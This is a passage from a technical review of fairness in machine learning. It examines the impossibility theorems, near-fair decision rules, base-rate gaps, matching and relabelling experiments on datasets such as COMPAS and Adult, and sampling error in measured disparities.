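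The evidence of harm is weaker. Of the three near-fair cases that got worse, one had its gap grow only from 1.8 points to 1.9. The other two are farm loans, where the method also changed how many borrowers the model flagged. The original models used the default threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer maximizes balanced accuracy, which favours flagging more people when the outcome is rare. For gradient boosting, the share of loans predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, though only 5% actually defaulted. A wider gap in points is unsurprising when every rate is several times higher. The relative gap narrowed, with partnerships going from being flagged 0.65 times as often as corporations to 1.04 times.

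The same change of objective complicates the apparent success on Lending Club. Before the constraint, gradient boosting flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest, and afterwards about equally often. It equalized the rates by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%, when 20% actually defaulted. An unconstrained model that maximized balanced accuracy would have separated the constraint's effect from that of the new objective, but Narla didn't run one.

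A more basic gap in the study as a test of the impossibility theorems is that Narla does not report PPV, or error rates after enforcing demographic parity. The paper gives selection rates after enforcing equalized odds only for the ACS data, where the gradient boosting model's ratio of Black to white selection rates rose from 0.72 to 0.83. The paper also cites cases where one constraint worked much better than the other as a sign of how far the criteria can diverge. For gradient boosting on school mathematics, for example, enforcing equalized odds cut the equalized odds disparity by 64%, while enforcing demographic parity cut the demographic parity disparity by 9%. Those figures come from separate runs and show that one constraint was harder to achieve than the other, which could happen even if the two were compatible.

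### Does the base-rate gap predict which methods work?

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) more broadly compared seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on 44 datasets. Different choices of protected attribute gave 136 prediction settings, and training all eight on five random splits of each produced 5,440 models. Many of the methods' effects were negligible, with accuracy or fairness measures changing by 0.01 or less. No method was consistently best. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven never ranked first on either demographic parity or equalized odds, although every method ranked first on equalized odds at least once across the full collection.

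Simson and colleagues then trained random forests to use a dataset's properties to predict how well each method would work. The difference in base rates was critical for some methods and negligible for others. How well the other features predicted the protected attribute mattered more consistently. This fits the results from individual datasets, where the base-rate gap alone was a poor guide. However, the forests predicted changes in equalized odds and demographic parity, not in PPV, so the results don't show how the gap affects the conflict between PPV and error rates.

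The type of method may be a somewhat better guide. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares methods on synthetic data generated with privacy protections that add noise. Post-processing gave a better balance of fairness and predictive performance than pre-processing in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons. The average advantage was only about 0.02 in distance from the ideal point, and it applied to measures based on selection rates and error rates. The COMPAS and ACSIncome results show that post-processing can do well on those measures while the difference in PPV grows.

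## Searches for decisions that nearly meet several criteria

Enforcing one fairness criterion often widens the difference between groups on another, as the COMPAS and ACSIncome results showed. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep the groups close on several criteria at once, accepting a small difference on each. The theorems about exact equality leave room for this, but how much depends on the base rates, the tolerance, and whether the decision rule must work from recorded features or can use people's actual outcomes.

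### The room that a tolerance leaves

Bell and colleagues begin with FPR, FNR and accuracy, because the algebra is simple. A group's overall error rate is p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR. Suppose one group has base rate p and the other has p + g, and the second group's FNR and FPR exceed the first's by a and b. The second group's error rate then exceeds the first's by

g × (FNR − FPR) + (p + g) × a + (1 − p − g) × b

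where FNR and FPR are the first group's rates. With a tolerance of γ on all three measures, this total must lie between −γ and γ. The last two terms are a weighted average of a and b, so they lie between −γ and γ as well. The first term can therefore be at most 2γ in size, which means that FNR and FPR can differ by at most 2γ/g.

On a graph of FPR against FNR, the pairs that satisfy this condition form a diagonal strip across the unit square. When g is at least 2γ, the two triangles outside the strip have legs of length 1 − 2γ/g, so the strip covers 4γ/g − 4γ²/g² of the square. When g is smaller, the strip covers the whole square. The next table uses a tolerance of five points.

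| Base-rate gap (points) | Largest difference between FPR and FNR (points) | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 77 | 95% |
| 20 | 50 | 75% |
| 30 | 33 | 56% |

These shares give equal weight to every pair of rates, useful or not, so they may make the conflict look milder than it is. In half of the strip, FPR and FNR add up to more than 100%, which means the classifiers there do worse than random guessing.

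Using accuracy instead of PPV also makes the problem easier. If two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a classifier's FPR and FNR are both 20% in each group, its accuracy is 80% in both. This puts the classifier in the middle of the strip, even though its PPVs are 80% and 63%.

Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for the combination of FPR, FNR and PPV, so they had a computer count the solutions with all rates rounded to whole percentages. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. The totals depend on the rounding, but comparisons between them are informative. Base rates of 40% and 50% (an odds ratio of 1.5) allowed more solutions than 10% and 20% (an odds ratio of 2.25), although the gap is ten points in both cases.

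### Choosing people whose outcomes are known

Bell and colleagues then looked for near-fair decisions in five sources of real data: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese student records, the Taiwanese Credit Card Default file, a Bangladeshi diabetes survey and the ACS tasks for one US state. They combined 16 outcomes with various protected attributes to form 32 pairs.

For each pair, an optimization program searched for a list of a given number of people. It had to keep each group's FPR, FNR and PPV between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group without lowering the list's overall PPV. The program had access to everyone's outcome and could have filled short lists entirely with people who had the outcome, so the researchers capped PPV at 70%.

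The program found a suitable list for 29 of the 32 pairs, and for 15 of those it found one at every list size. The table shows some of the easy and hard cases, including all three failures. Where there are more than two groups, it gives the highest and lowest base rates.

| Outcome and attribute | Base rates | Gap (points) | Odds ratio | List sizes that worked (share of records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
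| Mathematics exam, by sex | 31.3%, 30.9% | 0.3 | 1.0 | All |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 10.7%, 4.3% | 6.4 | 2.7 | None |
| Income, by sex | 47.1%, 35.8% | 11.4 | 1.6 | All |
| Card default, by education | 25.4%, 10.5% | 14.9 | 2.9 | None |
| German exam, by rural or urban home | 27.0%, 8.6% | 18.4 | 3.9 | None |
| Income, by race | 44.9%, 25.3% | 19.6 | 2.4 | 5–50% |
| Long commute, by race | 69.2%, 48.5% | 20.6 | 2.4 | 5–55% |
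| Diabetes, by sex | 90.1%, 44.8% | 45.3 | 11 | 5–10% |

Most of the 32 pairs were not hard tests. The base-rate gap was under ten points in 24 of them, including 15 where it was under five. Of the eight pairs with larger gaps, two had no solution and only one, income by sex, had a solution at every list size. When the researchers split the census groups by race and sex together, the largest income gap rose to 30 points and the range of list sizes with solutions narrowed to 5–35% of records, though all five census tasks still had solutions.

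The gap between base rates in percentage points does not reliably predict which searches fail. Bell and colleagues found no solution for the German exam but many for commuting, which has a larger gap, and they attribute this to commuting's base rates being closer to 50%. The odds ratio between the groups' base rates accounts for much of the difference. By Chouldechova's identity, it equals the product of three ratios between the groups: the FPRs, the odds that a positive mark is correct, and the TPRs with the groups swapped. For a list of 5% of the German exam records, the tolerances let these ratios reach about 1.2, 2.0 and 1.6, giving a product of 3.8, just below the required 3.9. When the researchers raised the PPV cap to 85%, where the same tolerance on PPV allows a larger ratio of odds, lists of 5–10% became possible.

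The diabetes data had solutions at an odds ratio of 11, which seems to contradict this, but any program would have to miss most of the people with the outcome. A list of 5% of these patients with a PPV of 70% can include only about 6% of them. Ignoring rounding to whole people, the limits would allow a list that includes 10% of the men with the outcome and 2% of the women with it. The FNRs would be 90% and 98%, well within the permitted ratio, although the program would find men with the outcome five times as often as women with it.

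A larger limitation is that the program chose people by their outcomes rather than their recorded features. Its inputs were each person's group and outcome, the list size and the limits, so the results depend on base rates and group sizes and not on how well anyone could predict the outcomes. Bell and colleagues reason that if a fair list exists, so does a model that would select it, but that model could be a lookup table with one entry per person. A usable classifier has to choose by recorded features, so it cannot distinguish between people whose records are identical. The researchers acknowledge that finding such a model is a separate, open problem.

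### A near-fair rule from the COMPAS score

ProPublica's COMPAS counts are enough to construct a near-fair rule that can be applied without knowing defendants' outcomes. Suppose that, among defendants rated higher risk, a court treated a randomly chosen 45% of Black defendants and 15% of white defendants as low risk. On average, the rates would be as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference (points) |
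|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 24.7% | 19.9% | 4.7 |
| FNR | 60.4% | 55.6% | 4.8 |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 |
| Selection rate | 32.4% | 29.6% | 2.8 |
| False omission rate | 45.9% | 31.1% | 14.9 |

With a tolerance of five points, this rule satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity together. Much of the conflict now appears as a wider gap in the false omission rate, the share of defendants rated low-risk who are re-arrested. That share would be 46% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants, a gap of about 15 points, compared with 6.1 under the original ratings.

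The rule is also less accurate, at 61% instead of 65%, and it flags about 1,180 of the 2,867 people with a new arrest, down from 1,874. Like Pleiss and colleagues' method, it ignores information about randomly chosen people, though a higher cutoff for each group might achieve similar rates with less loss. The result is fragile too, because Barenstein's correction to the file widens the difference in PPV to about six points.

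### How much predictive power near-equality allows

For demographic parity and equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola derive how much predictive power a given tolerance allows. They start by splitting the difference in selection rates into two parts. One is a weighted average of the differences in TPR and FPR, and the other is the base-rate gap times TPR − FPR in one of the groups. It follows that, in each group,

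TPR − FPR ≤ (selection-rate gap + larger error-rate gap) / base-rate gap

where the larger error-rate gap is whichever is bigger, the difference in TPR or the difference in FPR. TPR − FPR measures how informative the decisions are. It is zero for random guessing and 100 points for perfect prediction.

On Adult, the base-rate gap between men and women is 19.9 points. If selection rates and error rates may each differ by five points, TPR − FPR can be at most 10/19.9, or about 50 points (for example, a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%). Two-point tolerances lower the limit to about 20 points. Without fairness constraints, the best cutoffs on the researchers' scores gave a TPR − FPR of 63 points in one group and 73 in the other, so even the five-point tolerances would reduce predictive power.

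Matsui Smola and Smola compared several methods with this bound on Adult, COMPAS and California census income. The census gap is only 8.6 points because they compared white respondents with everyone else. They first tested three methods that re-encode people's features to hide group membership, varying how strongly each favoured fairness over accuracy. Every result fell below the bound, most of them well below. As the researchers note, no result could have landed above it, so the experiment shows that these methods gave up more than the base rates required but doesn't test the theorem.

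They then used a linear program to find the most informative rule for each level of disparity. The program sets a separate, partly random cutoff for each group on the scores of an ordinary model. It reached the bound only up to the most informative rule with equal error rates. The last column of the table gives the difference in selection rates that this rule requires, which is the base-rate gap times the smaller of the values in the previous two columns.

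| Data | Base-rate gap (points) | Best TPR − FPR in the two groups (points) | Selection-rate gap with equal error rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.9 | 63 and 73 | 12.6 |
| COMPAS | 13.2 | 37 and 31 | 4.0 |
| California income | 8.6 | 64 and 64 | 5.5 |

In all 30 runs, ten on each dataset, the rule with equal error rates did as well as any cutoff in the group that was harder to predict. Further gains came only from the other group and required unequal error rates.

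With a tolerance of five points, COMPAS therefore allows demographic parity and equalized odds together with little loss, while Adult does not. This fits the earlier finding that enforcing demographic parity on COMPAS also almost equalized the error rates. On new rows, the total disparity was 1.09 times the minimum on Adult and 1.005 times on the California data. It was 1.87 times the minimum on COMPAS, but that sample is too small to show whether the rule really fails to achieve the minimum.

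The bound doesn't involve PPV or calibration. An appendix by Matsui Smola and Smola covers calibrated scores, for which a better predictor reduces the conflict instead of increasing it. Let the spread be the average score of people with the outcome minus the average score of people without it, within one group. When both groups' scores are calibrated, a weighted average of the groups' differences on Kleinberg and colleagues' two balance conditions equals

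base-rate gap × (1 − spread)

The base-rate gap in ProPublica's file is 12.1 points, so keeping both differences within five points requires a spread of at least 59 points. Pleiss and colleagues could not equalize the false positive rates of calibrated COMPAS scores, which implies that the spread among Black defendants was below about 24 points. With a spread that small, at least one of the two differences must exceed nine points. The near-fair rule for COMPAS avoids this limit only because equal PPV is a weaker requirement than calibration.

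Better prediction doesn't help satisfy the remaining pair of criteria, equal average scores and calibration. If average scores for men and women on Adult differ by no more than five points, then the base rate minus the average score must differ between the two groups by at least 15 points.

### Two methods that adjust scores

In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) try to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time, each within a tolerance. Their method, MFOpt, sorts a trained model's scores into bins and moves members of each group between bins with set probabilities. An integer program finds the smallest total movement that meets all three tolerances and keeps the bins in order of risk.

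The researchers first compared two solvers for this problem on six census tasks, a heart disease dataset and COMPAS. On COMPAS, the better solver preserved much more of the score's ability to rank people, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.51 for the other.

They then compared MFOpt with two other fairness methods, using random forests as the original models. In each comparison, they set the tolerances at half the disparity left by the original model or the competing method, whichever was smaller. The table gives the results on new data. Each figure after AUC is the largest difference between groups in any bin, in percentage points.

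| Model | AUC | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison, original | 0.747 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| First comparison, MFOpt | 0.747 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Second comparison, original | 0.832 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 14.7 |
| Second comparison, MFOpt | 0.831 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 15.5 |
| Second comparison, Pleiss and colleagues' method | 0.815 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 41.5 |

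MFOpt reduced the first two disparities by between a quarter and just over half, with almost no loss of AUC. Both changes in predictive parity were small and within the margin of error. Hsu and colleagues suggest that poorly calibrated random forests may be the cause and propose calibrating the model first. They also conclude that trade-offs between fairness definitions "can be negligible", but on new data their method clearly improved only two of the three criteria.

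Measuring differences bin by bin also makes disparities look smaller than they would be for an actual decision. Suppose there are 20 bins, and each of the top ten contains one percentage point more of group A than of group B. If everyone in those ten bins receives a positive decision, the selection rates differ by ten points, although no single bin exceeds a one-point tolerance. Base-rate gaps can add up in the same way, so with 20 bins, one-point tolerances on demographic parity and predictive parity rule out only base-rate gaps above about 11 points.

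Zehlike and colleagues' method, FAIM, lets users assign weights to calibration and the two balance conditions instead of requiring every difference to be small. The weights add up to one. For each group, FAIM works out how the scores would be distributed if each criterion were the only goal. It then finds a compromise between the three distributions and shifts the group's scores to match it, moving them as little as possible. The rationale is that courts often settle conflicts between rights by partly satisfying each one. For small or well-secured loans, the researchers suggest weights of 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for balance among people who would not default and 0.15 for balance among people who would.

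One test of FAIM used 100,000 simulated loan applicants, with scores that strongly favoured one group. At the usual cutoff, the favoured group had a false positive rate of 87% and the other group 0%, while the false negative rates were 0.2% and 99%. Weighting the three criteria equally changed the false positive rates to 56% and 6% and the false negative rates to 3% and 45%. Accuracy rose from 85% to 88%, which is less surprising given that the original scores were deliberately distorted.

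Even with all the weight on balance among people without the outcome, the false positive rates were 39% and 2%. According to Zehlike and colleagues, a criterion that receives all the weight should be met exactly. The shortfall probably comes from the last step, which has to treat group members with the same original score alike, whatever their true outcome.

FAIM made almost no difference on COMPAS, because hardly anyone crossed the line between low and higher risk. COMPAS had correctly classified only 47% of the people with a score of 5, and the researchers recommended abandoning the model instead of trying to make it fair. They also used FAIM on 62,461 articles from the online fashion shop Zalando, comparing well-known brands with little-known ones. Giving the three criteria equal weight reduced the difference in FNR from 23 points to 17 but left the difference in FPR at 12. The researchers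 could not rule out that a mixture of goals might make all three criteria worse, though they never saw this happen.

### Is near-fairness a counterexample?

Bell and colleagues conclude that the impossibility theorem is "not a rigid barrier to equitable machine learning". This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns exact equality, though Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved a version for approximate equality. Hsu and colleagues also say that the theoretical limits still hold. The disagreement is over how large a difference can be before it matters.

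A tolerance in percentage points can allow a large relative difference when the rates are low, as with the false positive rates in KDD Census-Income. Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiment to avoid this problem, but ratios allow large gaps in percentage points when the rates are high, as with the FNRs in the diabetes data. The near-fair rule for COMPAS passes the five-point test but narrowly fails the ratio test because Black defendants' FPR is 1.24 times white defendants'.

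The claim that fairness is possible in practice is strongest for demographic parity and equalized odds, where the minimum disparity is known and a simple method can reach it. The claim also holds for PPV and error rates on COMPAS if a five-point difference is acceptable and the court is willing to miss more of the people who are later re-arrested. Calibrated COMPAS scores predict too poorly to come within five points of balance, so the claim does not hold for them.

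Whether a five-point difference is small depends on what happens to the people affected. Under the near-fair rule for COMPAS, the FPR is 4.7 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. If Black defendants had the same FPR as white defendants, about 85 fewer of those with no later arrest would be rated as higher risk.

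## Experiments that change the base-rate gap

The searches for near-fair decisions took each dataset's base rates as given. Larger gaps often made the search harder, but the datasets also differed in other ways, so the results can't show how much the gap itself contributed. Some researchers have therefore altered the gap within a single dataset. This is hard to do without changing something else, such as the size of a group or the meaning of the label.

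### Why comparing datasets is not enough

Goethals and colleagues trained a model on each of six datasets and measured how much overall precision fell when they enforced demographic parity or equal opportunity. They selected the same number of people with and without the constraint, and averaged the loss over selection rates from 1% to 100%. The table's last column is a separate calculation, explained below. Gaps and losses are in percentage points.

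| Dataset | Base-rate gap | Disadvantaged group's share | Share with the outcome | Average loss, demographic parity | Average loss, equal opportunity | Largest loss for a perfect model, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Census | 29.9 | 50% | 48% | 2.8 | 0.7 | 16 |
| CelebA | 29.8 | 39% | 21% | 6.9 | 0.9 | 34 |
| COMPAS (rated low risk) | 24.6 | 60% | 52% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 11 |
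| Law School | 19.8 | 16% | 89% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Adult | 19.5 | 33% | 24% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 4.0 | 32% | 14% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6 |

Fitzpatrick17k has the smallest gap and the smallest loss of precision, but across the other datasets the gap predicts the loss poorly. Law School and Adult have almost the same gap, yet demographic parity reduced precision five times as much on Adult. Dutch Census and CelebA also have matching gaps, but their losses differ by a factor of 2.5.

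Goethals and colleagues suggest that Law School's cost is low because its disadvantaged group is small, which leaves few decisions to reallocate. That is probably part of the reason, but the share of students who pass seems to matter more. Suppose a perfect model selects exactly as many people as have the outcome. Without a constraint, its precision is 100%. Under demographic parity it must select the same share of each group, so it has to take some people without the outcome from the group with the lower base rate. The resulting loss of precision is

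base-rate gap × first group's share × second group's share / overall base rate

This is 18 points for Adult and 3 for Law School. Group sizes account for a factor of 1.7 in that difference, and overall base rates for a factor of 3.7. The measured losses are consistent with this explanation. When Goethals and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy, which doesn't divide by the number of people selected, it averaged 0.7 points on Law School and 1.1 on Adult. Most of the contrast between the two datasets therefore comes from using precision rather than accuracy to measure the loss.

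(Goethals and colleagues write that a perfect model's largest cost equals the base-rate gap. The formula gives a similar number for CelebA, 34 points against a gap of 30, but a very different one for Law School.)

Comparisons across domains have the same problem, and even identical data can give different results. Narla ran two evaluations on the Law School data, one with race among the model's inputs and one without it, and their disparities differed slightly.

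### Changing one property of Adult at a time

Because datasets differ in many respects, Goethals and colleagues also altered Adult in four ways, one at a time, and measured the average loss of precision again.

| What they changed | Effect on the cost of fairness |
|---|---|
| Smaller base-rate gap | Lower, especially for demographic parity |
| Fewer women, removed at random | Lower |
| Random noise in everyone's features | Lower |
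| Random noise in women's features only | Higher, especially for equal opportunity |

The first row is the most direct evidence that the base-rate gap itself increases the performance lost by enforcing fairness, but Goethals and colleagues do not say how they changed the gap. Deleting high-earning men or low-earning women would change the group sizes and the overall base rate, while switching labels would weaken the relationship between income and the other features. Either could affect the performance loss independently of the gap.

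Removing women also changes more than group size. Because women have the lower base rate, removing half of them would raise the overall share of high earners from 23.9% to 26.5%.

The noise experiments don't change the base rates, and they show that a small loss of precision from enforcing fairness isn't always a good sign. When everyone's features are noisy, the loss is small because the model has less precision to lose. When only women's features are noisy, equal opportunity causes a large loss because the model finds high-earning women less reliably, and men's true positive rate has to fall to match theirs.

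How much a fairness constraint lowers accuracy or precision also depends on how many people the decision-maker selects. If that number is fixed, each person the constraint adds replaces someone else. When almost nobody or almost everybody is selected, only a few replacements are possible, which limits the loss of accuracy. Precision can still fall substantially at low selection rates, because a few replacements can make up a large part of a short list.

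The loss of precision was greatest at low selection rates on Adult, COMPAS and the two image collections, at medium rates on Dutch Census and at high rates on Law School. A perfect model's loss peaks when the selection rate equals the overall base rate. This matches the results on every dataset except COMPAS. Goethals and colleagues only partly agree with Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) that fairness can be achieved with almost no loss of precision when very few people are selected. They found this only where the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model predicted well.

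All of these experiments measure the cost of fairness, so they say little about the conflict between equal PPV and equal error rates.

### Matching similar defendants

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that matching, a method from causal inference, can be used to modify equalized odds and predictive parity so that they no longer conflict. For example, one compares Black and white defendants of similar age and with similar records, instead of all Black defendants with all white defendants. If the matching covered everything relevant to the outcome, the matched groups would have equal base rates, and the theorems would force no conflict between the modified criteria. The theorems would still apply to the original groups, whose base rates would remain unequal.

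Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tested matching on 8,732 COMPAS records, counting scores of 5 or more as positive. They made one dataset of people charged with battery and another of people charged with theft, and divided each into 18 subgroups by sex, age band and number of prior offences. To give both races the same mix of subgroups, they deleted surplus records from the battery data and added records to the theft data.

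The published results don't include base rates after matching, but these can be calculated from the published error rates and PPVs using Chouldechova's identity. The calculated base rates also reproduce the published differences in selection rate. The table shows the size of each difference in percentage points, not its direction.

| Data | Records | Base rates: Black, white | FPR difference | FNR difference | PPV difference |
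|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All charges | 8,732 | 39.5%, 28.7% | 22.4 | 20.0 | 5.1 |
| Battery, before matching | 1,366 | 35.2%, 22.4% | 16.1 | 19.7 | 8.2 |
| Battery, after matching | 1,052 | 32.3%, 24.5% | 11.1 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| Theft, before matching | 1,105 | 39.9%, 40.0% | 16.4 | 13.2 | 3.5 |
| Theft, after matching | 1,458 | 39.1%, 41.4% | 9.3 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

In the battery data, matching removed 23% of the records and narrowed the base-rate gap from 12.8 to 7.8 points. The differences in FPR and FNR fell by about a third, and the difference in PPV by almost half. One would expect these reductions if the base-rate gap were causing the conflict.

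The theft data are harder to explain that way. Their base rates were equal before matching, so the theorems did not require a disparity, yet the error rates differed by 13 to 16 percentage points. Matching reduced those differences by more than 40% while slightly widening the base-rate gap. It presumably worked by making the groups more alike in age and criminal record, which are correlated with COMPAS scores. The same effect may have contributed to the battery results, so they can't be attributed to the smaller base-rate gap alone.

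Honenberger and colleagues conclude that matching partly resolves the impossibility in practice. Their measure adds the differences in TPR and FPR and subtracts the difference in PPV. Matching reduced it from 27.6 points to 20.0 in the battery data. But the measure would also be a perfect zero for a score with large TPR and FPR differences that added up to an equally large PPV difference. The separate differences are more informative, and after matching they show less unfairness on every criterion for battery but not for theft.

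Stricter matching narrowed the differences further. One version paired each Black defendant with a white defendant who had the same sex, age, charge and number of prior convictions. A base-rate gap of 5.6 points remained, and the FPRs still differed by 8.4 points. Finding enough pairs required using some records up to seven times, and the share of people with more than one prior offence dropped from 51% to 20%. Honenberger and colleagues advise against using the matched dataset because it no longer resembles the original.

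The choice of variables to match on also matters. Honenberger and colleagues acknowledge that matching on criminal records hides part of the unfairness if those records reflect uneven policing.

### Equalizing base rates in hiring data

Another way to remove the gap is to delete rows until the base rates agree. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Fairness*, using data from an audit study in which researchers had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, compared with 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The résumés were comparable by design, so without discrimination the callback rates should have been equal. Few fairness datasets offer such a clear reason to think the whole base-rate gap is bias.

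Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks. Before training, they randomly deleted older applicants who hadn't been called back until both age groups had the same callback rate. Doing this to the whole dataset would remove about 6,300 of the 21,945 older applicants who weren't called back. Each model then selected the top 16% of applicants in a separate test set.

The researchers judged these selections first by the original callbacks and then by repaired labels. To repair the labels, they used a random forest to estimate how each applicant's chance of a callback would change with age. They then withdrew callbacks from the younger applicants who seemed to have benefited most from their age and gave the same number to older applicants, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. The next table shows the random forest's results. A positive number means a higher FPR for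 younger applicants. A false positive here is an applicant selected without deserving a callback, so a positive number counts as discrimination against older applicants.

| Training data | Test labels | FPR difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 |
| Base rates equalized by deletion | Original | −3.1 |
| Base rates equalized by deletion | Repaired | 4.2 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 1.7 |

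Deletion seemed to have overcorrected when measured against the original labels, leaving a small preference for older applicants, but the preference for younger applicants remained when measured against the repaired labels. A neural network trained on the equalized data had a 9.5-point difference on the repaired labels, which is the source of the "≈ 10%" disparity in the abstract. Narla and *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé-screening tools, both quote the 10% without mentioning that the random forest's figure was less than half as large.

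Deleting rows equalizes the callback rates but doesn't change the remaining labels. A younger applicant who got a callback because of age is still a positive example, and most of the older applicants turned down because of age are still negative ones. The repaired test set also had equal base rates, so the theorems can't explain the disparity that remained there.

The direction of the disparity is more certain than its exact size. Equalizing callback rates across the whole dataset takes about 400 label changes in each age group. Whichever labels were changed, the FPR difference could move by at most about 5.5 points if the selections stayed the same. The random forest's result moved by 7.3 points, so relabelling alone can't account for all of it. The published algorithm also gives callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest estimated penalty for their age, though the stated aim was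 to help those whose age had been decisive. Even a well-chosen repair is an estimate, because the audit study measures how much discrimination there was but doesn't identify which applicants suffered it.

Sariola and colleagues also added a kind of bias the audit study was designed to avoid. They dropped rows so that 90% of younger applicants but only 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. A neural network trained on equalized data then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points when tested on the original labels, and younger applicants by 27 points when tested on the repaired ones. A company's own hiring records could easily contain such a correlation, and the company would have no audit study to show what the callback rates should have been.

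### Two labels for the same people

Researchers don't have to guess which labels are wrong if a dataset has two labels for each person. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents such a dataset, based on records of school students. One label records whether a student succeeded, and the other is a guess by someone who saw a description of the student. The guesses were biased against male students.

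In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used 856 of these records to compare fairness methods. They trained every model on the guesses and tested it against both labels, so the students, features and predictions were the same in each comparison. Models showed the usual trade-off when judged by the guesses, losing accuracy as they became fairer, but fairer models were more accurate when judged by what the students actually achieved. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual outcomes.

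The same predictions can differ in measured accuracy depending on whether they are scored against people's guesses or actual outcomes. Suppose half of 1,000 boys and half of 1,000 girls succeed, but the guessers expect 400 boys and 600 girls to succeed. A model that reproduces the guesses perfectly must be wrong about at least 100 boys and 100 girls. A model that predicts every outcome correctly satisfies demographic parity, but it disagrees with at least 200 guesses, so it looks less accurate than the biased model when scored against them.

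The example assumes that boys and girls succeed equally often. If they didn't, demographic parity would reduce accuracy on the actual outcomes too. The benefit in other datasets therefore depends on the base-rate gap in the better label, which Defrance and colleagues do not report. The guesses contain ordinary mistakes as well as bias, and the actual outcomes may also be biased, as the researchers note. The dataset covers 856 students and is much smaller than the census tasks in the same benchmark, which have only one label.

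Researchers can also create the second label themselves. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) start from real datasets with little discrimination, treat them as fair, and add controlled amounts of label bias or selection bias. They can then train a model on the biased version and evaluate it against the original. Unlike human guesses, this method lets them control the type and amount of bias, but the results depend on how closely the added bias resembles real bias. A dataset with little measured discrimination may also contain discrimination that its labels don't capture.

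### Changing the examples shown to a language model

With a language model, researchers can change the base-rate gap in the prompt without retraining anything. In *DecodingTrust*, an early test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned rows of Adult into text and asked the models to predict who had a high income. They varied the gap among the people to be classified in one experiment and among the solved examples in the prompt in another. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on balanced test data but less fair on unbalanced data. Examples with a larger gap made the predictions less fair, and a few balanced examples made them fairer.

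The experiment with solved examples is the better controlled of the two because it changes only the prompt, not the people being classified. When the test data change instead, some of the measured unfairness is unavoidable. Even a perfect model violates demographic parity when base rates differ, so a model can look less fair because it makes fewer mistakes.

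## Sampling error and how far benchmark results carry

Most of the error rates quoted so far come from a single test set, and a different random draw of people would have given somewhat different figures. The size of the difference depends on the number of people used to calculate each rate, often a small fraction of the rows in the dataset.

### The margin on one group's error rate

If a classifier's error rate is r among m people, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly

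r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/m)

For the FNR, m is the number of people in the group who have the outcome. For the FPR it is the number who don't, and for the PPV it is the number marked positive. The margin on a difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins.

German Credit has 310 women, 35.2% of them bad risks, so a 30% test set holds about 93 women, including about 33 bad risks. If a classifier misses 30% of those 33, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/33), or 16 points, so the true FNR could be from 14% to 46%. At the same miss rate, the margin for men is 12 points, and the margin for the difference between the sexes is about 20 points.

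| Dataset and group | Group members in a 30% test set | Members with the outcome | Margin on an FNR of 30% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci, non-white candidates | 15 | 4 or 5 | 40 or more |
| German Credit, women | 93 | 33 | 16 |
| KDD Census-Income, women | 44,433 | 1,113 | 3 |

The rates that Le Quy and colleagues published for German Credit imply that their test set contained 29 bad-risk women and 62 bad-risk men. Their logistic regression correctly identified 8 of the women and 15 of the men. The difference is 3 points with a margin of error of 19, so it doesn't show whether the model was better at identifying bad risks among women or men. The difference is clearer among good risks, where the model correctly accepted 58 of 59 women and 128 of 150 men, a gap of 13 points with a margin of about 7. However, Fabris and colleagues warn that the file's sex labels are unreliable.

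The formula stops working on Ricci. If a classifier finds all five promoted non-white candidates in a test set, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but an exact calculation allows a true FNR of up to 52%. The train-test split can also change the base rates. Le Quy and colleagues' model predicted every outcome correctly in their Ricci test set, so the gap in its selection rates equals the base-rate gap among those rows, which was 17 points, compared with 30 in the full file.

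Even a very large dataset can leave a wide margin of error on PPV. KDD Census-Income has 284,556 rows, but at the baseline model's error rates, the model would mark only about 370 women in a test set as positive, 55% of them correctly. The margin of error on that 55% is 5 points.

Sampling error also affects the COMPAS audit. In ProPublica's table, the difference in FPR is 21.4 points with a margin of error of 3.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference in PPV is 3.8 points with a margin of error of 3.9, so it could be close to zero or close to 8 points. The data are therefore insufficient to determine whether COMPAS meets predictive parity within a five-point tolerance.

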